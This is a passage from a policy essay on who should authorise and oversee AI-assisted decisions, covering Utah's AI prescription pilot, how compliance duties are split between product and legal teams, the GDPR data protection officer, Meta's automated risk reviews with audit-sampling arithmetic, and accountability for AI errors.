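The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. Physician approval was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it does not justify the second phase, when that approval ends. The board's objection applies mainly to the second phase. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

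A vendor should supply evidence for transferring a decision to AI, but it should not approve the transfer. Although Doctronic knows its system best, it profits from moving to the next stage, and its own physicians produced the results. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start (quoted by TechTarget).

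An employer that uses the AI, such as a hospital or insurer, has a similar conflict of interest, because it saves money by cutting human review. But it also sees its own patients and staff, so it can notice problems that don't show up in the vendor's overall figures. It should be free to keep more human review than the regulator requires.

Professional boards can judge which errors are dangerous and what a careful practitioner would ask. But their members may also want to protect their profession's work, so a board with an unlimited veto could block a system that helps patients who can't find a doctor. Leaving doctors out, as the pilot did, is no better. Its oversight board consisted of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

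A legislature has the best claim to decide whether software may hold a power that the law reserves for licensed people. But it is poorly suited to judging whether 250 cases went well, and a state legislature can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether its system is a medical device that needs federal approval. Experts have raised similar questions about Doctronic, whose executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

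Where the law reserves decisions for professionals, the legislature should therefore decide which kinds may pass to AI and which public body may authorise each stage. That body should set numerical targets with the professional board before the pilot starts, have independent reviewers measure the results, and publish its reasons for moving to the next stage. If the board objects, the public body should have to respond in writing before it gives the AI any more authority.

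Returning to human approval should require much less agreement. The vendor, the employer and the regulator should each be able to do this on their own, and the professional board should be able to do it temporarily while the regulator investigates. Some of these pauses will prove unnecessary, and patients will wait longer for their prescriptions during them. But if everyone had to agree first, the AI would keep issuing prescriptions while they argued about whether it was safe.

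## Dividing the interpretation of obligations between product and compliance teams

Any company that builds or buys an AI tool faces a conflict of interest similar to the vendor's. Before the tool launches, someone has to work out what the law and the company's contracts allow. That could be the product team, which designs, builds and launches the tool and whose managers usually judge it on delivery, or the compliance team, made up of legal, privacy, contract and regulatory specialists who report separately.

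In many companies, a product manager asks specialists "Can we launch this?" and they answer yes, no, or yes with conditions. That exchange combines five tasks that need different knowledge and mostly belong to different people.

### Five tasks behind one question

Suppose the insurer in the earlier examples wants to use its claims software in Texas, where an automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". To answer the product manager, people at the insurer have to:

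- **State the facts of the product.** The software generates a proposed outcome for every file, which may be a refusal.
- **Say what the law or contract requires.** A specialist concludes that a proposed refusal might count as part of the determination.
- **Turn that into product requirements.** The software must not generate proposed refusals for plans that Texas law governs.
- **Prove that the product meets them.** A tester runs 500 Texas files and finds no proposed refusals in the logs.
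- **Accept the risk that remains.** A court might treat the checklist of unmet criteria as part of the determination too, and an executive decides whether to launch anyway.

Merging the tasks makes it easy to skip one. A privacy lawyer might answer "yes, if the data is anonymous", and a product team that has deleted the names might take this as approval. But a conversation can still identify someone by job, town and illness, so it may not be anonymous under the GDPR. The lawyer stated a requirement and the team assumed the data met it, so nobody proved that it did.

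### Who should hold each task

The product team should state the facts, because its engineers know about details that appear in no policy document, such as a debugging log that keeps full messages for 90 days. The team should leave out legal labels and write "We keep the sender's address, the time and the length of each message" rather than "We only keep metadata", which is already partly an interpretation, so that a specialist has facts to interpret.

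Specialists should say what the law or contract requires. They know the case law and the company's other contracts, and they can give the same answer to two teams with the same question. They also have less to gain from a lenient reading. A product manager whose bonus depends on a June launch may sincerely conclude that an ambiguous clause permits it.

Specialists have incentives too, because colleagues will blame a lawyer who clears a launch that goes wrong but rarely one who blocks a launch that would have gone well. The lawyer should therefore cite the provision she relies on and state whether it clearly allows the use, clearly prohibits it or leaves room for argument. Product teams often can't tell whether they have heard "the law prohibits this" or "I advise against this", which have different consequences. The team may correct the lawyer's facts or ask for another specialist's opinion,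 but it may not choose the reading it prefers.

Writing the requirements takes both product and compliance teams. When Punzi and colleagues drew up their AI Act questions for recruitment systems, the researchers, developers and compliance staff first agreed on shared terms and a concrete system to discuss, then worked through the legal provisions in repeated exchanges. Punzi and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the questions improve compliance, but the method is sensible because developers can't build "appropriate oversight" without knowing what it means, and lawyers may not know that the stop button leaves queued requests running.

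The product team should build the controls and produce evidence that they work. Someone who didn't build the controls should check that evidence, because builders tend to test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the code.

The remaining task is risk acceptance, in which a named executive records a decision to proceed despite a known, unresolved risk. The executive should control the product's budget and be able to stop the launch. If a specialist accepts the risk instead, she gains a stake in the product's success and becomes a worse critic of it.

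It should also be one executive. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes AMA advice that makes executive accountability the first step in adopting health AI. The suggested leadership group includes eight kinds of executive, among them the general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer. They can all give useful advice, but if they accept a risk together, each can assume that somebody else examined it.

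The executive may accept uncertainty, such as the chance that a court will reject a reasonable reading of the law, but not a breach, even if the fine would cost less than the delay, because the company has no legal right to choose the fine over compliance.

Contracts are less clear-cut. Some economists defend "efficient breach", in which a company breaks a contract and pays damages because it gains more than the other side loses. That defence assumes the other side finds out and collects the damages. A customer may never learn that its data helped to train a model, so the company should let only the customer waive a contractual restriction on that use.

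### The Three Lines Model

Many companies describe this division of work using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) traces its history. The UK's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The IIA popularised its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020, because a business also has to take risks to succeed.

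The lines are roles, which need not match departments:

- The first line delivers products and services, and manages the risks they create.
- The second line provides expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on those risks.
- The third line is internal audit, which gives management and the board independent assurance that risk management works.

In the IIA's Three Lines Model, a product team is in the first line and a compliance function is in the second. The IIA's position paper on the model leaves responsibility for managing risk with the first line, so a specialist's approval doesn't relieve the product team of its own duty. The paper also describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are part of how management decides. Internal audit is independent of management, but it would lose that independence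 if it approved launches that it later had to audit.

One person can hold roles in both the first and second lines. Chartered IIA's *Explained* considers this a practical improvement for smaller organisations, but notes that financial regulators require a clear separation.

According to its *Statements of Position*, the IIA replaced its position paper on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026) points out in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks objects that the new definition of the second line would fit a great many people, including information security staff who both run controls and advise on them. Marks also doubts that the Three Lines Model changes any decision a board would make.

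Experience in finance somewhat supports that doubt. FMSB's *3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by a standards body for financial markets, reports that problems kept occurring despite firms' efforts, which periodically led people to see the model as badly designed, badly implemented or both.

When a team is interpreting the law, "expertise" and "challenge" could mean either advice that the product team may ignore or an interpretation that binds it. Protecht proposes that the first line makes decisions, the second improves them and the third provides assurance about how people make them. That works for most business risks, but if a product team may decide what a clause means after hearing advice, it can decide that the clause permits the launch. A company that uses this three-line model should therefore add a rule that a specialist's interpretation stands until a more senior specialist changes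 it.

### The data protection officer

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives the data protection officer a special position. Public bodies must appoint one, and so must companies whose core activities involve regular, large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of special category data such as health records.

Article 38 requires the company to involve the officer in every data protection issue in good time. Nobody may instruct her on how to do her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for doing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. Her tasks under Article 39 include advising the company and its staff, monitoring compliance, and dealing with the regulator.

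The controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data, makes the company's decisions, not the data protection officer. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, for example, a controller must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. This written analysis covers whether the processing is necessary, what could go wrong for people and how the company will prevent it. The controller must ask the officer for advice but carries out the assessment itself. If a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing starts.

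Thomas Helbing's *Tasks of the Data Protection Officer* explains that the officer is not herself responsible for data protection. His *Position of the Data Protection Officer* adds that management may depart from her recommendations but should document why. Leaving her out is riskier than disagreeing with her, because a company that fails to involve her properly or early enough risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

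The officer may have other duties, but they must not lead her to set the purposes and means of processing, because she would then have to review her own choices. The leading case is the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) (C-453/21). FC was both data protection officer of a German company and chair of its works council, which represents employees. The company dismissed him as officer in 2017 at the request of the state data protection authority, and he sued.

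The Court of Justice held that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interests if her other duties would have her determine the "objectives and methods" of processing personal data. National courts must decide this case by case, considering the company's structure and policies. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled that a data protection officer typically cannot also chair the works council.

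Regulators had already taken a similar view. Matheson's *Two Hats, Many Clashes* quotes earlier European guidance that a data protection officer cannot hold a position that leads her to determine the purposes and means of processing personal data. In 2020, Belgium's regulator fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. Norway's regulator later imposed a fine of 4 million kroner for reasons similar to those in the X-FAB judgment, according to Mondaq's *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, But Not All*.

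These cases are awkward for companies that want the officer to run the whole compliance function and approve every launch. Someone who approves every use of data comes close to choosing how the company uses it. A power to block unlawful designs is easier to defend, but Article 39 doesn't list it among the officer's tasks either. It is safer to have another privacy specialist interpret the law and agree the requirements, and have the officer advise on the result. A company with only one privacy specialist can hire an outside officer on a service contract, which Article 37 allows.

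The pending reform of the GDPR seems unlikely to change the data protection officer's role. The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June 2026 draft of the member states' position, dropped a proposed amendment to Article 37. That amendment concerned only whether companies must send the officer's contact details to the regulator.

### Central approval, embedded specialists and self-assessment

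A company with 40 product teams has to choose how they reach a specialist, which takes little organising at a company with one product and one lawyer. Three arrangements are common.

| | Central approval | Embedded specialists | Self-assessment against written standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow if many launches are waiting | Fast, if the specialist has time | Fastest for routine changes |
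| Consistency | High | Lower, as specialists in different teams drift apart | High where the standards are specific, poor elsewhere |
| Independence | High | At risk from daily contact with the team | Low |
| Knowledge of the product | Low | High | Highest |

Under central approval, a compliance office reviews every launch. The same few people see all the questions, so they notice when several teams ask for the same exception. But they know each product mainly from a form, and they may never hear about choices that engineers didn't think to include.

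Waldman's *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), based on interviews with engineers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies, suggests that this happens often. Chief privacy officers had described ambitious programmes, but little of that reached the engineers. Many engineers thought of privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or encrypting data, and made design choices with no privacy specialist involved.

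Embedded specialists work inside product teams, so they hear about a design while it is still easy to change. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy leaders in five countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) and considered privacy practice strongest in the US and Germany. Leading companies there tended to combine a powerful privacy officer with privacy staff spread through the business units. However, the interviewees were describing their own programmes, and Waldman's interviews with engineers are a reason to be cautious about how far those programmes reached.

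In *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 12 people who promoted privacy among their fellow developers. The champions relied heavily on informal discussions, and found code reviews and practical training more instructive than general awareness courses. A central office can't easily have informal discussions with 40 teams. But the champions also reported conflicts over priorities and unclear ways to measure success, so being on the team didn't give them the authority to win an argument.

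Compliance specialists who work closely with a product team can lose their independence. *The three lines of defence*, an article from Risk.net, warns that the business side of a bank can influence risk managers so strongly that they become pushovers, while those who keep too far away may grow wary of helping to solve its problems. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman argues that technology companies lead even committed privacy staff to serve the company's interest in collecting data. The compliance function should therefore set an embedded specialist's pay, write her appraisal and move her to another team every few years, although she will lose some product knowledge with each move.

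With self-assessment, a product team checks its own changes against written standards and asks a specialist only about questions the standards don't settle. This suits companies that release many small changes, and Meta has gone further by automating some of its reviews. The weakness is that developers may understand privacy too narrowly. In *Privacy by Designers*, Hadar and colleagues (2018) interviewed 27 developers and found that they thought of privacy in terms of data security, mainly as keeping outsiders away from data. A developer with that view could truthfully report that a set of transcripts is secure, but overlook that the company itself isn't allowed to use them.

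The wording of the standards can reduce this problem. The team can't answer "Does this change use customer data for a new purpose?" without interpreting the law. The standards can instead use a factual question, such as "Does this change copy customer text out of the system where the customer entered it?", and a specialist can decide in advance what should happen if the answer is yes.

None of these studies counted breaches under each arrangement, so they can't establish which is safest. Staffing is a good reason to combine the arrangements. Suppose a company makes 200 product changes a month and has five specialists who can each spend 100 hours a month reviewing them. At three hours a change, central approval would take 600 hours, and the backlog would grow by about 33 changes a month. If written standards cover 150 of the changes, the specialists can spend six hours on each of the other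 50 and three hours checking each of 15 random self-assessments, for a total of 345 hours.

A large company could use self-assessment for those 150 changes and embedded specialists for most of the rest. It should keep a small central group to settle new questions and disputes and publish its interpretations, so that embedded specialists stay consistent with one another.

### Training a support assistant on customer transcripts

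Suppose a European company sells help-desk software to 600 businesses. Its product team wants to train a support assistant on two million transcripts of conversations between those businesses and consumers, then offer the assistant to all 600. The company's contract with each business governs what it may do with that business's data.

The product manager and lead engineer first sign a description of the data flow. The team would copy the transcripts to a separate training system, remove names and phone numbers with software that sometimes misses them, and keep the copies for 90 days. The finished model would serve every customer, and the team couldn't remove one customer's influence on it without retraining it. Copying customer text to a new system is a trigger in the company's written standards, so the team can't assess this project by itself.

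An AI system then searches the 600 contracts for clauses on data use and lists each one with a page reference. It reports the standard clause, which permits use of the data only "to provide the services", in 540 contracts and different wording in 45. It can't read the other 15, which are poor scans. The contract specialist confirms the 540 with an ordinary word-for-word comparison that includes later amendments, then reads the remaining 60 herself and finds none more generous than the standard clause.

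She now knows which words apply and has to decide what they allow. The product director argues that improving a service is part of providing it, and that the company already uses transcripts to find faults. The argument is serious because no software company could support its product without looking at customers' data. But the clause contains the word "only", the company already provides the services without this training, and the model would benefit other customers. Many software contracts permit use "to provide and improve" the services, which suggests that a company wanting that right would state it in the contract. Courts in many countries also read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it.

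The specialist's written interpretation covers three uses:

- The contract doesn't permit training one assistant for all customers.
- Training a separate assistant for each customer on its own transcripts is open to argument.
- Using a customer's transcripts to correct faults in its own service is allowed.

A privacy specialist adds that the GDPR leads to the same result. For these transcripts the company is a processor, an organisation that handles data on a controller's behalf. Article 28 allows it to act only on the customer's documented instructions. If the company chooses a purpose of its own, it counts as a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

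The product director still disagrees, which triggers escalation to the general counsel, who upholds the specialist's reading. The director also points out that the law may soon change. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that the proposed data omnibus would let companies rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, subject to conditions. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states have since agreed clarifications on the lawful ground for such processing. But even if this becomes law, it would supply only a legal basis under the GDPR, and the contract would still restrict the company to providing the services.

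The company therefore needs its customers' permission, and the impact assessment helps it decide what to ask for. The product manager drafts the assessment. The main danger is that the assistant might repeat one consumer's address or illness to a stranger. The data protection officer recommends leaving out the 40 healthcare customers, testing whether the model repeats personal details, and deleting the training copies after 30 days. The team accepts her first two recommendations but wants to keep the copies for 90 days, in case it has to redo a failed training run.

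The chief operating officer, the named executive, signs the assessment for the company. She chooses 90 days, records her reason and allows only two engineers to access the copies.

The contract specialist then offers the other 560 customers an amendment that names the new purpose and states that withdrawing can stop future training but can't remove a customer's influence from a finished model. Suppose 210 agree, 90 refuse and 260 never reply. The company may use transcripts from only the 210, because silence doesn't change the contract. Revising its online terms instead and treating continued use as agreement could be risky, because the US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that quietly changing terms to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

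By signing the contract, a business customer can waive its own rights under it, but not consumers' rights under the GDPR. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, advised in 2022 that a customer may authorise a processor to reuse data only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The company still has to inform consumers and deal with their objections.

Before training starts, a tester from outside the team compares the training data with the signed amendments. She finds transcripts from three customers who refused, because the filter matched account names and theirs had changed. No executive can accept that, so the team removes the transcripts and she checks again.

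The tester also plants 200 invented phone numbers in the training data, one per transcript, and later tries to make the model repeat them. Carlini and colleagues (2019) developed this method in *The Secret Sharer*. If the model repeats none of the 200, the rule of three gives a plausible upper limit of about 1.5 percent on the share of such numbers it would repeat, and only for the kinds of prompts she tried. The chief operating officer must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. She approves a launch for six months, after which the tester must repeat the test with new prompts.

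### Who signs, and what happens when they disagree

The table gives the decision rights for the transcript project. Other projects could use the same rows with different names.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who decides and signs | What triggers escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the data flow | Engineers | Product manager and lead engineer | Missing facts, or a new data source or supplier after signing, return the project to the specialists |
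| Meaning of the contract and the law | Contract and privacy specialists, using clauses the AI extracted | The same specialists | If the product team or another specialist disagrees, the general counsel decides |
| Product requirements | Product team | Product manager and specialist together | If they can't agree on whether a requirement is sufficient, the general counsel decides what the law demands |
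| Impact assessment | Product manager, with the data protection officer's advice | Chief operating officer, for the company | If a high risk would remain, the company must consult the regulator |
| Customer amendment | Contract specialist | An authorised signatory for each side | If a customer refuses or doesn't reply, the company leaves its data out |
| Proof that the product meets the requirements | Product team | A tester outside the team | A failed test stops the launch |
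| Remaining risk and launch | Product manager | Chief operating officer | If the risk exceeds a limit the board has set, the board decides. Nobody may accept a known breach |

Internal audit doesn't appear in the table because it signs nothing before launch. It should later sample finished projects and check that the people named did what they signed for.

Different people settled the two disagreements in the example because the subjects were different. The general counsel decided what the contract meant after the product director disputed it, and the chief operating officer decided how long the company should keep data after the data protection officer disputed that. If the chief operating officer could settle both, an executive who wanted the launch could overrule the lawyers on what a contract means. Giving both decisions to the general counsel would have her designing the product.

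A useful record of a disagreement fits on a page. It contains the question, the facts both sides accept, each side's reading and the provision that supports it, the decision, the decider's name and reasons, and the event that would reopen the matter. In the retention period dispute, the record would give the officer's argument for 30 days in her own words, then the executive's reason for choosing 90. The officer should be able to correct the account of her advice before anyone files it.

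Company lawyers may resist keeping such records, because a regulator or an opponent in court could obtain them and use the losing argument as proof that the company knew about the risk. That concern is legitimate, and rules on the confidentiality of legal advice differ between countries. The company can keep detailed legal analysis in a separate confidential memo and put only the facts, the conclusion and the business reasons in the shared record. The shared record should still mention the disagreement, because a GDPR controller has to be able to demonstrate its compliance, and a new product manager who finds no record of an objection may reasonably assume that nobody objected to using the transcripts.

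## Using AI for the first pass of compliance review

In the transcript project, AI only found the contract clauses, and specialists interpreted them. A company can also let AI tell product teams what they must do before launch, and involve a specialist only in some cases. The best-documented example is Meta, which carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year.

### How Meta changed its reviews

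People used to do almost all of this work. A team that wanted to launch a feature needed approval from risk assessors, who considered whether it might violate privacy, harm children or spread false information. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* described a new process, based on internal documents:

1. The product team completes a questionnaire about its project.
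2. In most cases it receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and sets requirements for addressing them.
3. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements, and launches.

Meta would automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments, according to the documents. People would still review some projects, such as those that posed new risks or whose teams wanted more feedback, but not by default. Decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

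Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write rules in advance for the parts of a decision that need no nuanced discussion, such as data deletion, and a system applies them. Any issue that the automated review flags or doesn't cover goes to a person.

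Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, gave a fuller account in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Protti says AI fills in documents, scans proposals for problems while a team is still writing code, and in most cases does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy. That could mean that an expert examines every result before launch, or that experts audit some later. The second seems more likely, because Protti also wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

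### Where authority moves

If Sherman is right, the people who write the rules decide the routine cases, much as they do when teams assess themselves against written standards. But the system still has to work out which rules apply to a project. Sherman's account and NPR's can both be true if people write the rules and AI uses the team's answers to select which ones apply. In that case, the AI effectively has authority over any project with an unusual feature it fails to recognise, because no rule is applied and nobody reviews the project.

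In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI only replicates patterns. They expect it to repeat Meta's past approvals and to miss new risks and a product's social context. The argument about past approvals applies to a model trained on them, but they offer no evidence that Meta's was. Their general claim is also too strong, since a model could notice that a feature lets strangers contact children even if nobody has reviewed such a feature before. Human approval had also failed, since by their own account legal, policy and engineering staff at Meta approved guidelines that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

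Meta's assurance that it automates only low-risk decisions is only as reliable as its method of classifying them. NPR's documents show that the company was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Some decisions in these areas may still be low-risk, such as changing the colour of a button on a teenager's account. But a target of 90 percent automation creates pressure to classify more projects as low-risk. If 20 percent turn out to need human review, the company must either miss the target or loosen its definition.

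Escalation rules based on fixed categories are harder to loosen. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which binds Meta after earlier privacy violations, requires a detailed written report on any new or changed product that presents a material risk. Its examples include products directed to minors and those involving health, financial or biometric information. A company could use the same categories to send projects to a specialist regardless of the AI's assessment.

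A product team can ask for human review, but it may have little reason to. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employer doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. Meta does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation, which she thought could reduce duplicated work as long as people kept checking the systems.

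The compliance function should therefore be able to review any project without the project team's consent, and to hold the launch during the review. Meta may have moved in the opposite direction. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, citing the news site The Information, reports that privacy teams might lose the authority to delay launches. If so, a specialist who noticed a misclassified project could only advise the team to wait.

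The process also depends on the team giving correct answers, and an honest team can be wrong about its own product. In 2023, the FTC's *Order to Show Cause* alleged that Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, had let some users talk to people their parents hadn't approved. When a child on an Android phone started a group chat by selecting several contacts at once, the app didn't check whether those contacts were approved to chat with each other. The fault lasted from June 2018 to July 2019. If a questionnaire had asked whether children could reach unapproved contacts, the team would probably have answered "no" in good faith. A human assessor reading that answer would have missed the fault too, but a tester who started a few group chats might have found it.

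Checking answers therefore requires evidence from the product itself, which AI can help gather by scanning code. Software can also enforce some requirements directly. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that places privacy controls at the point where software accesses data. These controls depend less on a team confirming its own compliance, but someone still has to identify the right requirement first.

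When AI fills in the documents, a busy team may confirm the answers without checking them, which is automation bias at the start of the process. If the AI describes the project incorrectly and then assesses it from that description, the error will probably carry into the assessment.

### How many high-risk projects get through

Suppose a company assesses 10,000 projects a year, 5 percent of them high-risk, and its questionnaire misses 10 percent of the high-risk ones. Then 50 high-risk projects a year pass without specialist review. Suppose also that the system clears 90 percent of all projects, the upper figure in Meta's documents.

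| | Sent to a specialist | Cleared automatically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Low-risk | 550 | 8,950 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Product teams will complain about the delay when low-risk projects go to specialists unnecessarily, so the company can easily see those 550 errors. It can't see the 50 projects that were cleared but needed specialist review, which are scattered among the cleared projects at a rate of one in 180. If the company adjusts the questionnaire in response to complaints, it will probably send fewer low-risk projects to specialists but clear more projects that need review.

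Whether letting 50 high-risk projects bypass the specialists is better than the old process depends on how many the specialists miss. Suppose that when they reviewed all 10,000 projects, they missed 15 percent of the high-risk ones, or 75. If they still miss 15 percent of the 450 they receive under the new process, or about 68, the total missed rises to about 118. To match the old total of 75, they would have to miss less than 6 percent of the 450.

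They might manage that, since they have a tenth as many projects and can spend much longer on each, but not if the company cuts their numbers in proportion. In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. In a leaked memo, Protti attributed the cuts to "a more consistent and automated process". Radical Compliance cautions that the published parts of the memo don't mention AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the years before, so AI may not be the main cause.

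### Sampling the cleared projects

A company can estimate the number of missed projects by having specialists fully review a random sample of those the system cleared. If they review 900 of the 9,000, they will find about five high-risk projects on average. Each sampled project represents ten, so finding five gives an estimate of 50.

The estimate is rough because five finds in 900 give a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 21 to 116 missed projects. Since specialists received 450 high-risk projects, the questionnaire's miss rate could be from about 5 to 21 percent. At three hours a project, reviewing the sample takes 2,700 hours, compared with 30,000 for reviewing every project.

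A small sample can be badly misleading. If the company reviews 100 cleared projects, it has a 57 percent chance of finding none of the 50 high-risk ones. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with as many as 270 high-risk projects among those cleared. A company that reports a successful audit of its automated decisions should therefore report how many decisions it examined. Protti writes of "dramatically better outcomes" at Meta but gives no sample sizes or error rates.

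The company can find more of the missed high-risk projects by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 cleared projects involve a new use of data, and these include 30 of the 50 misses. If specialists review 450 of these projects and 450 of the other 8,000, they will typically find about 14 high-risk projects in the first group and one in the second. If they instead reviewed 900 projects chosen at random from all 9,000, they would typically find about five.

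To estimate the total, the company has to weight these finds. Each one in the first group represents about 2.2 projects and each one in the second about 18, which gives 31 + 18 = 49. The estimate is hardly more precise than before, because it depends heavily on whether specialists find zero, one or two risky projects in the larger group. But the company has found ten more risky projects that it can stop or fix.

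The reviewers should start from the design and the working product, since the system may have cleared the project because of a wrong answer on the questionnaire. As in a blind re-decision, they shouldn't know what the system decided, so the company should mix in some projects that the system flagged. The reviewers will still miss a few high-risk projects. If they recognise only 80 percent of them, finding five suggests that the system wrongly cleared about 63 rather than 50.

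The company should review the sample before launch if possible, while it can still stop a project. The review won't catch misses outside the sample, but it can reveal why they happened. Suppose three of the five teams answered "no" to "Does this feature collect health data?" because their features infer pregnancy from purchases rather than asking about it. The company can then reword the question and send it to every team whose project it has cleared.

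### Outside checks on Meta's reviews

The FTC's 2020 order requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or changed product, and to document the decision. It doesn't specify that a person must conduct the review, so an automated one might comply if it properly assesses the risks and safeguards.

The order is stricter about checking the reviews. Every quarter, Meta must send an independent assessor a list of all its privacy decisions, and the assessor could draw a random sample of cleared projects from that list. The assessor reports every two years for 20 years. The assessor must identify the evidence examined, such as sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on what Meta's management asserts. A company with no such order could give its internal auditors the same kind of list and hold them to the same rule about evidence.

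Little of what the assessor finds becomes public. The consulting firm Protiviti completed the first assessment in 2021, and Facebook and the FTC heavily redacted it before release. Swift (2021) reports in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* that Protiviti found the foundations in place but wanted substantial further work, including on independent oversight. Protiviti also observed that product teams run the day-to-day controls in nearly all effective privacy programmes. One redacted passage, on opportunities that Facebook should pursue faster, appears to concern AI and other automation, so Protiviti may have encouraged the change that Meta's critics oppose.

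In 2023, the FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. Meta disputes the agency's power to change the 2020 order this way. An appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025), and the government asked the trial court to reject Meta's renewed motion in April 2026 (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). In November, Meta was still arguing that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The case began before Meta automated its reviews, and a ruling on the FTC's powers wouldn't settle whether those reviews work.

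A newer settlement will be more open to the public but covers less. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta settled allegations of harm to teenagers, which it denied, with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and data, and the public will see summaries of the findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). But the auditor will check promises such as daily time limits for teenagers, rather than the risk review.

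Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want the law to make companies publish their risk assessments. Companies could reasonably object that an assessment may reveal an unreleased product or a weakness that attackers could use. That objection doesn't apply to publishing how many cleared projects specialists sampled, how many of those were high-risk, and what the company changed as a result.

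## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision is wrong

Even careful review and auditing will let some wrong decisions through, and someone then has to answer for them. That can mean paying compensation, facing professional discipline, or correcting the decision and explaining it. These can fall to different parties. For example, a hospital's insurer may pay compensation for a mistake, while a doctor loses her licence over it.

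The person with formal authority over a decision may have had little influence on the outcome, although it seems fair to hold her responsible because she had that authority. She is also usually the easiest person to blame.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they could barely control, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

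One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. They made a serious mistake, but the panel did not directly show the valve's position.

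Someone in a moral crumple zone may still deserve some blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that her phone had distracted her, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. She could have watched the road but had no power to fix the software or change how Uber supervised its drivers.

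### Lawyers who file invented citations

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what it contains, whoever or whatever drafted it. Language models sometimes invent court cases with plausible names and quotations, and lawyers have cited these cases in filings.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to understand the limits of their AI tools and to verify the output. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises, but she must check the citations in anything she files in court. The opinion also advises law firm managers to set clear AI policies and train their staff. It is advisory, so enforcement is up to courts and state regulators.

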